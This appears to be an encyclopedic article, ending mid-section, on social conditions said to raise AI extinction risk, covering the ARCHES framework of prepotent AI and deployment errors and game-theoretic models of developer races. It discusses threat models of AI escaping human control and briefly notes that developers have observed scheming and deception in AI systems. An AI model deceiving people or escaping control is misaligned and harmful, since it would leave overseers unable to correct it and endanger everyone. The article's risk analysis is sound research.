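# Social conditions that raise existential risk from AI: development races, economic displacement, human enfeeblement and avoiding talk of extinction

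## Four social conditions and the deployment errors they are said to cause

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI leads to human extinction. Most research on it concerns the AI systems themselves, particularly whether a powerful system would do what its makers want. A smaller body of work looks at the society that builds and uses these systems. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Andrew Critch and David Krueger, 2020) describes four social conditions that could make people more likely to deploy an AI system that humanity cannot survive. These are unsafe races between developers, the loss of humans' economic role, the weakening of human abilities, and a failure to discuss extinction risk well.

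Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and Krueger at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They wrote mainly for AI researchers, and most of their report covers twenty-nine directions for technical research. The four social conditions take up about three pages. Critch and Krueger limit existential risk to extinction, though many writers also include permanent collapse or permanent loss of control. They chose extinction because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. They say they are not trying to show that extinction from AI is likely. The conditions are therefore hypotheses, each with a briefly sketched mechanism.

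The scheme has two tiers. Tier 1 contains errors, one causal step from extinction, by which people deploy an unsurvivable AI system. Tier 2 contains the social conditions, which make those errors more likely.

### Prepotent and unsurvivable AI

The scheme depends on a property that Critch and Krueger call prepotence. An AI system is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, including through farming and industry, and if no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed that they should. Redirecting the change does not count as stopping it.

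A system does not have to outdo people at everything to be prepotent. Critch and Krueger suggest several abilities that might be enough: doing science and engineering better than the world's experts combined, copying itself and consuming resources faster than people can respond, or persuading nations to hand over control of their resources. They compare a system that copies itself quickly to a virus, which can kill a large animal just by getting past its immune system, without being more intelligent than the animal in any ordinary sense. "System" here covers any collection of automated decision-making units, whoever made them and whether or not they cooperate, so an economy full of competing programs could be prepotent even if no single program in it is.

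Unsurvivable AI is prepotent AI whose deployment would create conditions in which humans cannot live. (Critch and Krueger mostly call it misaligned prepotent AI.) A catastrophic deployment happens when someone puts an unsurvivable system into use or when a system already in use becomes unsurvivable. It can therefore happen years after the release of a harmless system, if the system gains a new ability or a war leaves people less able to withstand it. People might still be able to steer the changes caused by a merely prepotent system toward something they can live with, but after a catastrophic deployment they can, by definition, no longer prevent extinction.

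### The human fragility argument

Why expect a prepotent system to be unsurvivable? The human fragility argument goes like this:

1. Humans can live only within narrow physical limits. They need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, a certain range of temperature, pressure and radiation, and air and water free of many poisons. Machines can work on the seabed, in space and on Mars.
2. A prepotent system would by definition change the Earth on a global scale, and people could not stop it.
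3. Many kinds of change, if they went on long enough, would breach at least one of the limits. Any particular route to a breach is unlikely, but there are a great many routes.
4. So deploying a prepotent system with no effort to make it safe would probably leave the Earth unsurvivable.

Critch and Krueger put no numbers on step 3, but an invented example shows how it works. Suppose there are twenty limits and a given change has a 10 percent chance of breaching each, independently of the others. The chance that it breaches at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Engineers who protected the oxygen supply would presumably protect the water too, and if the change would breach either all twenty limits or none, the chance drops back to 10 percent.

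The main objection is that nobody picks an AI system at random from all possible systems, and the makers of a prepotent system could design it to respect the limits. Critch and Krueger largely grant this. Their conclusion covers only systems deployed "absent any effort to render it safe", and they write that if AI researchers as a whole engaged deeply with the problem, "perhaps that would be enough". They leave open whether less care would be enough. They cite Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which predicts failure in complex and tightly coupled systems, and, as evidence against it, studies of organisations that have run hazardous systems for decades without incident. If survival depends on how much care people take, then social conditions that reduce that care matter a good deal, which is why the scheme includes them as a second tier.

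A team at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, tested a related claim by trying to work out how an AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). Nuclear war would probably fall short, because people are too numerous and too dispersed. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, though a combination of engineered pathogens might come close to killing everyone. But a few hundred megatons of the most potent greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic the world produces in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth for people to live. That finding fits the premise of narrow limits, as does a remark in *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, that some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened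 now.

Vermeer added that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. This counts against the fragility argument, since Critch and Krueger are mostly concerned with unintended side effects. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group in Amsterdam, answered in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that taking control of a population seldom requires killing most of it. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. An AI that had taken control could cause extinction later, by any means and at any pace. The group admits that this is speculative and that calculation can do little to settle it. Still, the reply exposes a limit of the RAND exercise. Vermeer's team studied how hard it would be to cause extinction while people could still resist, and by definition people can no longer resist a prepotent system.

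### Five deployment errors

Critch and Krueger sort catastrophic deployments by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the developers. Every case ends up under exactly one of five headings:

- No single responsible developer. One group runs a powerful system that lacks some key ability, another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it, and the system learns of the algorithm and becomes prepotent. Neither group built the result.
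- Unrecognised power. A single team built the system but pays too little attention to what it does after release, and fails to see that it is becoming prepotent.
- Unrecognised misalignment. The team knows that its system is prepotent, wants it to do lasting good, and overestimates how well its behaviour fits with human survival.
- Involuntary release. The team suspects that its system is dangerous and is still studying it when hackers steal the code and run it.
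- Voluntary release. A military builds an unsurvivable system to threaten its enemies, in the mistaken hope of controlling it.

The errors have separate headings, but they tend to occur together. A team that underestimates its system's power will have planned its safety work for a weaker system, so it is likely to misjudge the system's alignment as well.

In an interview for the Future of Life Institute, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch said the most likely source of existential risk was the side effects of many competing AI systems with many owners, where no single developer is responsible. A small precedent is the flash crash of May 2010, when trading algorithms from various firms interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off US shares within minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage. Critch and Russell (2023)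 later used the crash as an example in *TASRA*, which sorts large-scale harms in general into six types by who is accountable. They warn that a complete list is not necessarily useful, since sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also give a complete list.

### The four conditions

In an unsafe development race, the hope of wealth or power leads competing teams to take risks that would be irresponsible from society's point of view. Economic displacement means that most humans have nothing to trade that AI-run producers need, and so have no bargaining power to protect the species' survival. Human enfeeblement occurs when AI assistance or interference weakens people, physically or mentally, or their institutions. Discourse impairment occurs when people and institutions cannot jointly assess extinction risk from AI because talking about it has become difficult.

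The table shows which errors Critch and Krueger say each condition makes more likely.

| Condition | No single responsible developer | Unrecognised power | Unrecognised misalignment | Involuntary release | Voluntary release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe development race | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Economic displacement | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Human enfeeblement | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
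| Discourse impairment | none named | none named | none named | none named | none named |

The rows describe different kinds of link between social conditions and deployment errors. A race leaves developers less time and money for safety and security, and a military group that is losing might deploy its system out of desperation. Enfeeblement affects whoever has to manage dangerous technology inherited from abler generations. With displacement, the machine economy is itself the unsurvivable system, and no single developer is responsible for it. Critch and Krueger say only that discourse impairment makes for worse collective decisions and gives individuals fewer chances to improve their judgement. They do not spell out how this leads to a deployment error, though one guess is that people who never discuss a danger may fail to recognise it in their own system.

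They call the list of conditions non-exhaustive, in contrast to the list of errors. War between great powers is an obvious absentee.

### What it means to raise the risk

A condition raises the risk if a catastrophic deployment is more likely with it than without it, other things equal. The philosopher Toby Ord applies the same test to what he calls risk factors. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he imagines a button that would remove any chance of a great-power war over the next century, and asks how far total existential risk would fall. He guesses that it would fall by about a tenth. Since he puts the total at one in six (counting unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction), pressing the button would remove about one chance in sixty. The reductions from different factors need not add up to the total risk, because removing one factor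 may also remove some of the harm that another would have done. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applies Ord's concept to AI and includes among the risk factors anything that leaves people less able to respond to a catastrophe.

The five errors make the test more exact. Each catastrophic deployment falls under only one error, so the total probability of such a deployment is the sum of the five errors' probabilities, and a condition's effect on the total is the sum of its effects on the five. A condition could raise one probability and lower another. For example, a race might leave less time for testing but make each firm guard its code more closely against thieves. Critch and Krueger, however, expect a race to weaken security too, because security is hard to arrange in a hurry.

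A condition can therefore exist, and even grow alongside the danger, without raising the risk. If rapid progress in AI attracts more competitors, races and dangerous systems will both become more common whether or not racing adds to the risk. Isolating the effect of racing would require a comparison with a world that had similar progress but no race, and nobody can observe that world. Ord himself calls the idea of risk factors dangerous, because people can too easily use it to justify work on whatever they already cared about.

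### Evidence about an event that has never happened

No catastrophic AI deployment has occurred, so nobody can count how often one follows a race or mass unemployment. Humanity's long survival is also of little help in estimating the risk. Critch and Krueger apply Laplace's rule of succession, which says that if an event has not occurred in n trials, its chance of occurring on the next is 1/(n + 2). A hundred centuries without a natural extinction give 1/102, or about 1 percent, for the coming century. The rule makes sense for asteroids and volcanoes, which have changed little in that time, but AI is new. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the record is not similarly reassuring about dangers that humans create.

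Researchers can study the links in the chain separately. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each link needs its own support, since evidence for one step does not establish the whole pathway, and that known failures of existing systems do not establish a probability of extinction.

Formal models show what follows from their assumptions. For example, a game-theoretic model of a race can prove that under certain payoffs even a cautious developer does better by cutting corners, but it cannot show whether real developers face those payoffs.

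Laboratory experiments give stronger evidence about cause because researchers assign the condition at random. If some people do a task with an AI assistant and others without, and their skills later differ by more than chance would explain, the assistant is the likely cause. But these experiments are short and the stakes are low, and researchers cannot run them on whole civilisations.

Records of what developers have done, such as release dates, safety policies and incident reports, describe real organisations with money at stake. They can show that a condition exists and that developers' conduct changed. They are weaker evidence of why it changed, because firms that race may differ from other firms in many ways, and firms choose much of what they disclose.

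One can also check records for warning signs. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that none of the prerequisites of an AI catastrophe, such as systems that improve themselves or are strategically misaligned, had materialised, and that people should therefore lower their estimates of the risk. The absence of signs that a theory predicts does count against the theory, but some of these signs may since have appeared. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see the arguable beginnings of self-reinforcing improvement in the crucial role that coding agents now play in AI engineering, and Vermeer notes in Scientific American that developers have observed a capacity for scheming and deception. It is less clear how much these developments should raise anyone's estimate. Useful coding agents are weak evidence, since one would expect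 them even if AI posed no threat of extinction, but deception is harder to dismiss.

Historical analogy can show that a mechanism has worked on people at least once, but the conclusion depends on which cases are chosen. Critch and Krueger choose cases on both sides. Their hopeful example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which governments signed in 1987, fourteen years after scientists discovered the problem. Their pessimistic examples are the flash crash and the First World War, in which tactics lagged behind machine guns and mustard gas, with terrible results. Rendall and colleagues note that earlier arms races can teach us a lot about being overtaken by a rival or provoking a war, but that the competitors in those races never risked losing control of humanity's future to the thing they were building.

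## How competition can make developers accept more risk

In Critch and Krueger's sense, a race is unsafe when rivalry leads teams to risk the lives of people who have no say in the matter. The teams may know how hard it is to make a powerful system compatible with human survival and still be tempted to move money and staff from safety to capabilities to win. Most competition between technology firms is not unsafe in this sense. Two firms that hurry to release a better translation program may both cut corners, but the harm from a bad product falls mostly on their customers, who can switch to another company.

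An arms race is different again, because states build up weapons out of fear of each other's weapons, and they may do it carefully or carelessly. Companies in a single country can race recklessly with no military purpose. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts two AI races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and either could be unsafe. Some of the models below describe firms and others states, but the mathematics is often much the same.

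The usual argument for racing is "if we don't build it, they will". In game theory this is a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. If that is right, goodwill won't help, and only an enforceable agreement will. The alternative is a coordination game, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race, so reassurance might be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, both set out the prisoner's dilemma argument in order to dispute it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can.) Much of the disagreement between the formal models is about which of these games developers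 are playing.

### A race in which teams choose once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

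A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working system, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e is the team's enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the gap between them is Δ. The leader's safety level then follows in four steps:

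1. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ.
2. Winning that way would give the follower a payoff of just under s − Δ, because that is the probability that its system would work.
3. Letting the leader win would give the follower s(1 − e).
4. So the follower has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e.

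The leader wants to be as safe as it can without provoking a challenge, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap is larger than the enmity. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of a disaster is 80 percent. The follower never wins in this model, but the leader cuts its precautions because the follower could otherwise overtake it.

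If both capabilities are chosen at random between 0 and 1, small gaps between them are more common than large ones. Averaged over all possible gaps, the probability of disaster is 0.67 at enmity 1 and 0.42 at enmity 0.5.

Teams may also know less than this. The table shows the results of Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with µ = 1, for teams that know different amounts about who is ahead.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
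|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Only its own capability | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Every team's capability | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

In the first row, two moderately hostile teams that have no idea who is ahead both take full precautions, which is why the value is zero. Competition alone therefore does not make a race unsafe.

Going from two teams to five raises the risk everywhere in the table. When everyone knows everyone's capability, this happens because the two best teams are usually closer together in a bigger field. The risk can fall instead when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams cut corners under those conditions and a weak team seldom wins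 against four others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a different model and gets the more familiar result that more competitors raise the risk. In that model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms shifts it towards speed.

Teams that know nothing are the safest in every column, which Armstrong and colleagues find surprising. Such a team has to weigh a slightly better chance of winning against extra danger in all the cases where it would have won anyway. A leader that can see a rival close behind knows that it would lose the race by being cautious. More information doesn't always increase the danger, however. At enmity 0.5, teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only their own strength.

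Two features of the model limit what we can learn from it about extinction. The highest risks in the table arise when teams think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which would be a strange view if the disaster were extinction. Each team also chooses its precautions only once, so no team can offer to slow down if a rival does the same.

### Races in which rivals can respond

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop the second restriction in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, at any speed from 0 to 1. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. Disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety. It then strikes at some hazard rate (the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet) and permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows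 with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate, β. Racing means advancing at full speed, and pacing means staying level with safety.

In the simplest case, the hazard has the same value λ however far ahead of safety the firms get. If the firms are level with each other and with safety, and both race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they face the hazard λ. When λ is smaller than this gain in growth, racing together pays better than pacing together, and a safe pace cannot last.

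Even if the rival will race no matter what, a firm with a small lead can hold back for a while. It gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α but avoids the hazard while it stays in front. Holding back is worthwhile if λ is greater than (1 − g)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, values that Fudenberg and Koh use in one of their examples, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing its own plan, and there are three regions:

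- If the hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and what a firm does depends on what it expects of its rival.
- If it is above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

The middle region is a coordination game in which both firms prefer the safe outcome but neither can reach it alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader that slows down against a rival set on racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. Slowing down reduces its earnings by only about 1.5 percent, but that is enough to keep the race going.

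In this model, greater danger therefore makes the firms more restrained. But they count only their own lost profits, so a hazard can be too low to restrain them and still be far too high for everyone else. This is what makes a race unsafe in Critch and Krueger's sense. Firms that also cared about the public would pace more readily. Faster progress in safety and greater patience also favour pacing. But if the firms let capabilities get too far ahead of safety, the leader races on forever even under the pacing strategy, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost it too much.

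Two competing AI firms may both want to stop and still fail to do so. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem. In the model, a firm that stops cannot restart, and its rival finds out only after a delay.

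When one firm stops racing, its rival keeps advancing until it learns of the stop, so slow news prolongs the danger even if each firm is certain that the other is rational. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is 1 per unit of time, so a race would last one unit on average before disaster struck. If news of a stop took several units to arrive, disaster would probably come first. A firm would still do better by stopping than by racing forever, unless the news took more than 15 units on average to arrive. Beyond that point, both firms could rationally race forever.

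Firms find it even harder to stop when they doubt that their rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be a "crazy" type that never stops. When trust that the rival is rational is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling levels of trust, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. In the same example, if news travels almost instantly, a one-in-twenty chance that the rival is rational counts as high trust, because the danger is large compared with the profit from continuing and a firm has little to lose by stopping first. If the danger were milder, firms would need more trust.

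### When shared ruin drops out of the choice

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion, that the size of the disaster makes no difference to whether rivals race. Two states are close to deploying a powerful AI. The system is worth V if it is safe, which it is with probability π, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each state D. The first to deploy pays I for the investment, and the second gets a share S of the value. Their expected payoffs are:

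- First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares going first with going second. Going first is better than going second whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. Going first is better than no deployment only when V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region.

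For example, suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the chance of safety is one half, the investment is 1 and the loss from a disaster is 100. A state prefers going first to going second if the prize is worth more than 2, but going first has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is worth more than 102. At a prize of 50, the expected payoff is −26 for going first and −50 for going second, while both states would get 0 if neither deployed. Increasing the loss from a disaster to 1,000 raises the upper threshold to 1,002 but leaves the lower one at 2.

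The algebra is right, but the result depends heavily on the options the states have. Each can deploy first or let its rival deploy at the same moment with the same chance of disaster. Neither can prevent deployment altogether. If holding back made the rival less likely to deploy, or gave safety research more time, the disaster terms would no longer cancel, and Tan's own formula for π does rise with research time. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down reduces the danger for as long as it stays in front, which is why greater danger restrains the firms in that model.

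Tan discusses a similar objection, drawn from a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their model describes the time before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. His model seems to fit the last days of a race, if the rival really would deploy regardless. It is much less convincing for the years before, when a rival still has time to notice restraint and respond to it.

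Danger can even speed up a race. Suppose a state thinks that its own system would be safe with probability 0.5 and its rival's with probability 0.4. If D is the harm from a disaster, the state gains an extra D × (0.5 − 0.4) from going first, or 10 if D is 100. Tan calls this the saviour premium. The worse the possible disaster, the more urgently a developer that trusts its own precautions will want to beat a rival whose precautions it doubts. Tan points to Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, each of whom has justified racing partly by the need for an alternative to less trustworthy developers, although at most one of their companies can be the safest.

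Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that, above a critical market size, firms in their model race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

### How large the effect could be

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the effect of a race. Gan models three laboratories during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable, while 5 percent goes to safety. Knowledge about safety builds up over time, so a slower laboratory has more of it when it reaches each level of capability.

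The three racing laboratories each spend half their computing power on capabilities. They get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same share for all three, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, that share would be 0.06 percent. The period would then last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6 percent.

These figures come from assumptions about a scenario and do not estimate the real risk. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of competition so that racing laboratories choose the assumed speed. The model adds the comparison with the common rule and an explanation of the gap.

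Gan explains the gap by calculating how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a laboratory will accept it. Under the common rule, the answer is 0.25 percent, the monthly discount rate. A laboratory acting alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so it requires a reduction of 0.75 percent. The chance of winning the commercial prize before its rivals adds another 7.5 percentage points, for a total of about 8.3 percent. By this measure, the prize contributes far more to the gap than indifference to the harm done to others.

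That conclusion is fairly sensitive to its assumptions. When Gan tries a starting risk of 25 percent, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, and the contest for the prize explains, on average, less than half of the gap. If the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, no level of competition makes laboratories settle on the assumed speed. The benefit of delay depends even more on the assumption that safety knowledge grows with time. Without that growth, a slower pace would only add months of exposure to dangerous systems, and even the common rule would not slow the laboratories down.

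The model's results also cast doubt on partial measures. If one laboratory adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals cut their research share from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the risk falls only to 57 percent. If every laboratory has to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the laboratories race harder in response, and the risk is still 53.6 percent. Combining that safety share with a common rule would lower the risk to 4.1 percent. The White House Accord of September 2026 is a voluntary agreement on safety audits and sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race.

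### Why the models disagree about transparency

Armstrong and colleagues' table seems to favor secrecy, while Fudenberg and Koh argue for openness. Their paper *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* considers what happens if a firm can hide its newest models for some time before deploying them. A firm can then secretly abandon the agreed pace and build up a lead before its rival finds out. The longer this delay, the more tempting it is to do so. At low levels of hazard, pacing fails however short the delay, and at high levels it can survive any delay. At intermediate levels, it survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that third-party evaluators working inside the firms, such as the non-profit METR, could shorten the delay.

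The conflict comes mostly from what the firms can do with the information. A team that chooses its precautions only once has a reason to cut them when it learns that a rival is close, and it has no way to propose a truce. When firms can respond to each other, learning that a rival has slowed down gives a firm a reason to do the same. The information also differs, because Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether their rivals are keeping to the pace. Unfortunately, the same report will often reveal both, since an evaluator who certifies that a firm has not passed some level of capability also tells its competitors roughly how capable its systems are.

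Faster news about a rival's conduct can do harm. *Racing to Ruin* describes two ways for firms to stop. Both can stop on a date when each expects the other to stop, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. Faster news makes it safer to stop first, but it also reduces the loss from ignoring the date and waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. If both firms wait, neither stops. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, with the hazard still at 1 per unit of time. If news takes more than about 2.3 units to arrive, stopping on the expected date can work. If it takes less than about 0.56 units, stopping first works. Between those values, every equilibrium ends in disaster, so a modest improvement in transparency could make matters worse.

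Warning about a danger can also help competitors. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped defenders, but it also showed competitors what the company could now build. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory deciding whether to publish such evidence when a rival may respond by speeding up. In the model, laboratories with the most valuable lead keep quiet more often because they have the most to lose.

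Ding nevertheless finds that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident, provided that a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. Such a laboratory would stay silent if it expected its rival's reaction to do more harm than the warning did good. Paying laboratories to report can remove this guarantee, since some will then speak for the money. Ding notes that public records cannot show whether OpenAI changed its plans in response to Anthropic's disclosure. But OpenAI has reported starting a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

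In Gan's model, complete openness would end the race. If every laboratory immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead or gain by hurrying. Real publications are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign competitors, which the model ignores.

AI development looks more like a long race with many chances to react than like a single choice. To that extent, the case for letting rivals check each other's pace seems stronger than the case for secrecy. This supports verifying developers' conduct, but gives little support to publishing everything a developer can do.

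### What the models take for granted

All of these models give the winner something worth taking risks for, and their results change considerably if the prize shrinks. When Gan halves only the prize's share of the industry's value, the racing laboratories' risk falls from 75 percent to 49 percent. In Tan's model, as the second state's share approaches half, no prize is large enough to make going first worthwhile. Tan assumes, though, that the second state would get almost nothing because the first would use its AI to dominate every field. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that people may be overestimating the benefits of winning, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race as well. Nobody can be sure what the winner will get until someone wins, but developers act on what they believe, so a mistaken belief that the winner takes everything could be enough to start a race.

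The models also assume that safety costs speed. Rendall and colleagues state flatly that it is faster and easier to develop AGI without regard for safety. This must be true of some precautions, since a month of testing before release delays the release by a month. It is less clear for others. Work that makes a system follow instructions reliably also makes it easier to sell, so a developer in a hurry still has reason to do it. Competition would then mainly reduce the precautions that customers don't notice, which could easily include those against rare and extreme failures. The size of this effect depends on how much cutting corners helps a team win. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a higher µ means that cutting corners helps less, and raising µ from 1 to 3 lowers the risk between two fully informed enemies from 0.67 to 0.30.

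A third assumption is that developers know how dangerous their systems are. Fudenberg and Koh's firms know the hazard exactly. In the example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, if the true hazard is 1.2 but both firms believe it is 0.4, they will race, even though accurate beliefs would have given them good reason to hold back. Firms could also overestimate the hazard, but the errors do not simply average out. In what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, the developer that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead, and its decision affects everybody.

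Rendall and colleagues think that even officials who accurately understood the risk might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival.

### Could self-interest lead states to stop?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a state might choose a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every economically relevant field) purely out of self-interest. In the paper's model, each of two states either races or pauses. Racing improves a state's chance of building superintelligence first, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Winning safely is worth 1, while losing control gives both states a loss of C, which can be much larger than anything a state could gain by winning.

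In a winner-takes-all contest between two equally matched states, with fairly little uncertainty about the technology, each has a 50 percent chance of winning safely if both pause. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning to 82 percent, but it then runs the 15 percent risk. According to Roussel and colleagues' formulas, pausing is the better choice when C is above about 1.6 if the rival pauses, and above about 8.9 if the rival races.

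Two equally matched states can face three situations. If the harm from losing control is less than 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race (Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption). If the harm is between 1.6 and 8.9 times that value, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause (Trust). Above that, each pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). When one state is well ahead, there can be a fourth outcome, in which the leader pauses and the other races to catch up (Subversion).

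A moratorium is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value, the first cutoff falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence has a similar effect, because it makes a state less sure that a sprint will bring victory.

Extinction would surely be more than nine times as bad for a state as technological supremacy would be good. On these numbers, a state that took the danger seriously should pause even if its rival did not, yet neither the United States nor China has declared a moratorium. One explanation is that their governments think the risk is much lower than 15 percent. If the same gain in speed carried a 1 percent risk, a state would pause alongside a pausing rival only if C were at least about 38. Another explanation is that a government is not a single player with a single set of interests. Roussel and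 colleagues mention the American electoral cycle, which favors decisions that bring benefits within four years. Their model also has each state choose only once and leaves out the problem of checking whether a rival has paused.

They argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible, because open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes since 2023 suggest that people now take the loss of control more seriously. But these are little evidence of how governments weigh that concern against falling behind. Rendall and colleagues observe that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors, which is evidence against a moratorium becoming more plausible.

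## Evidence on whether racing lowers safety

Evidence on whether people in a race cut corners on safety comes mainly from experiments that put volunteers, and later language models, into artificial races, and from the record of how AI companies changed their precautions as competition grew.

### People in an artificial race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play an online game in which each ran a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won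 a prize of 100 points, which the players split if they tied.

Choosing Unsafe raised the winner's risk of a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. This risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. A player who finished behind faced no risk of a setback.

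These rules give players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 61 points when the maximum risk is 10 percent, but only 27 when it is 60 percent and 7 when it is 90 percent. A player who chooses Unsafe just once, against a rival who never does, wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 points even when the maximum risk is 90 percent.

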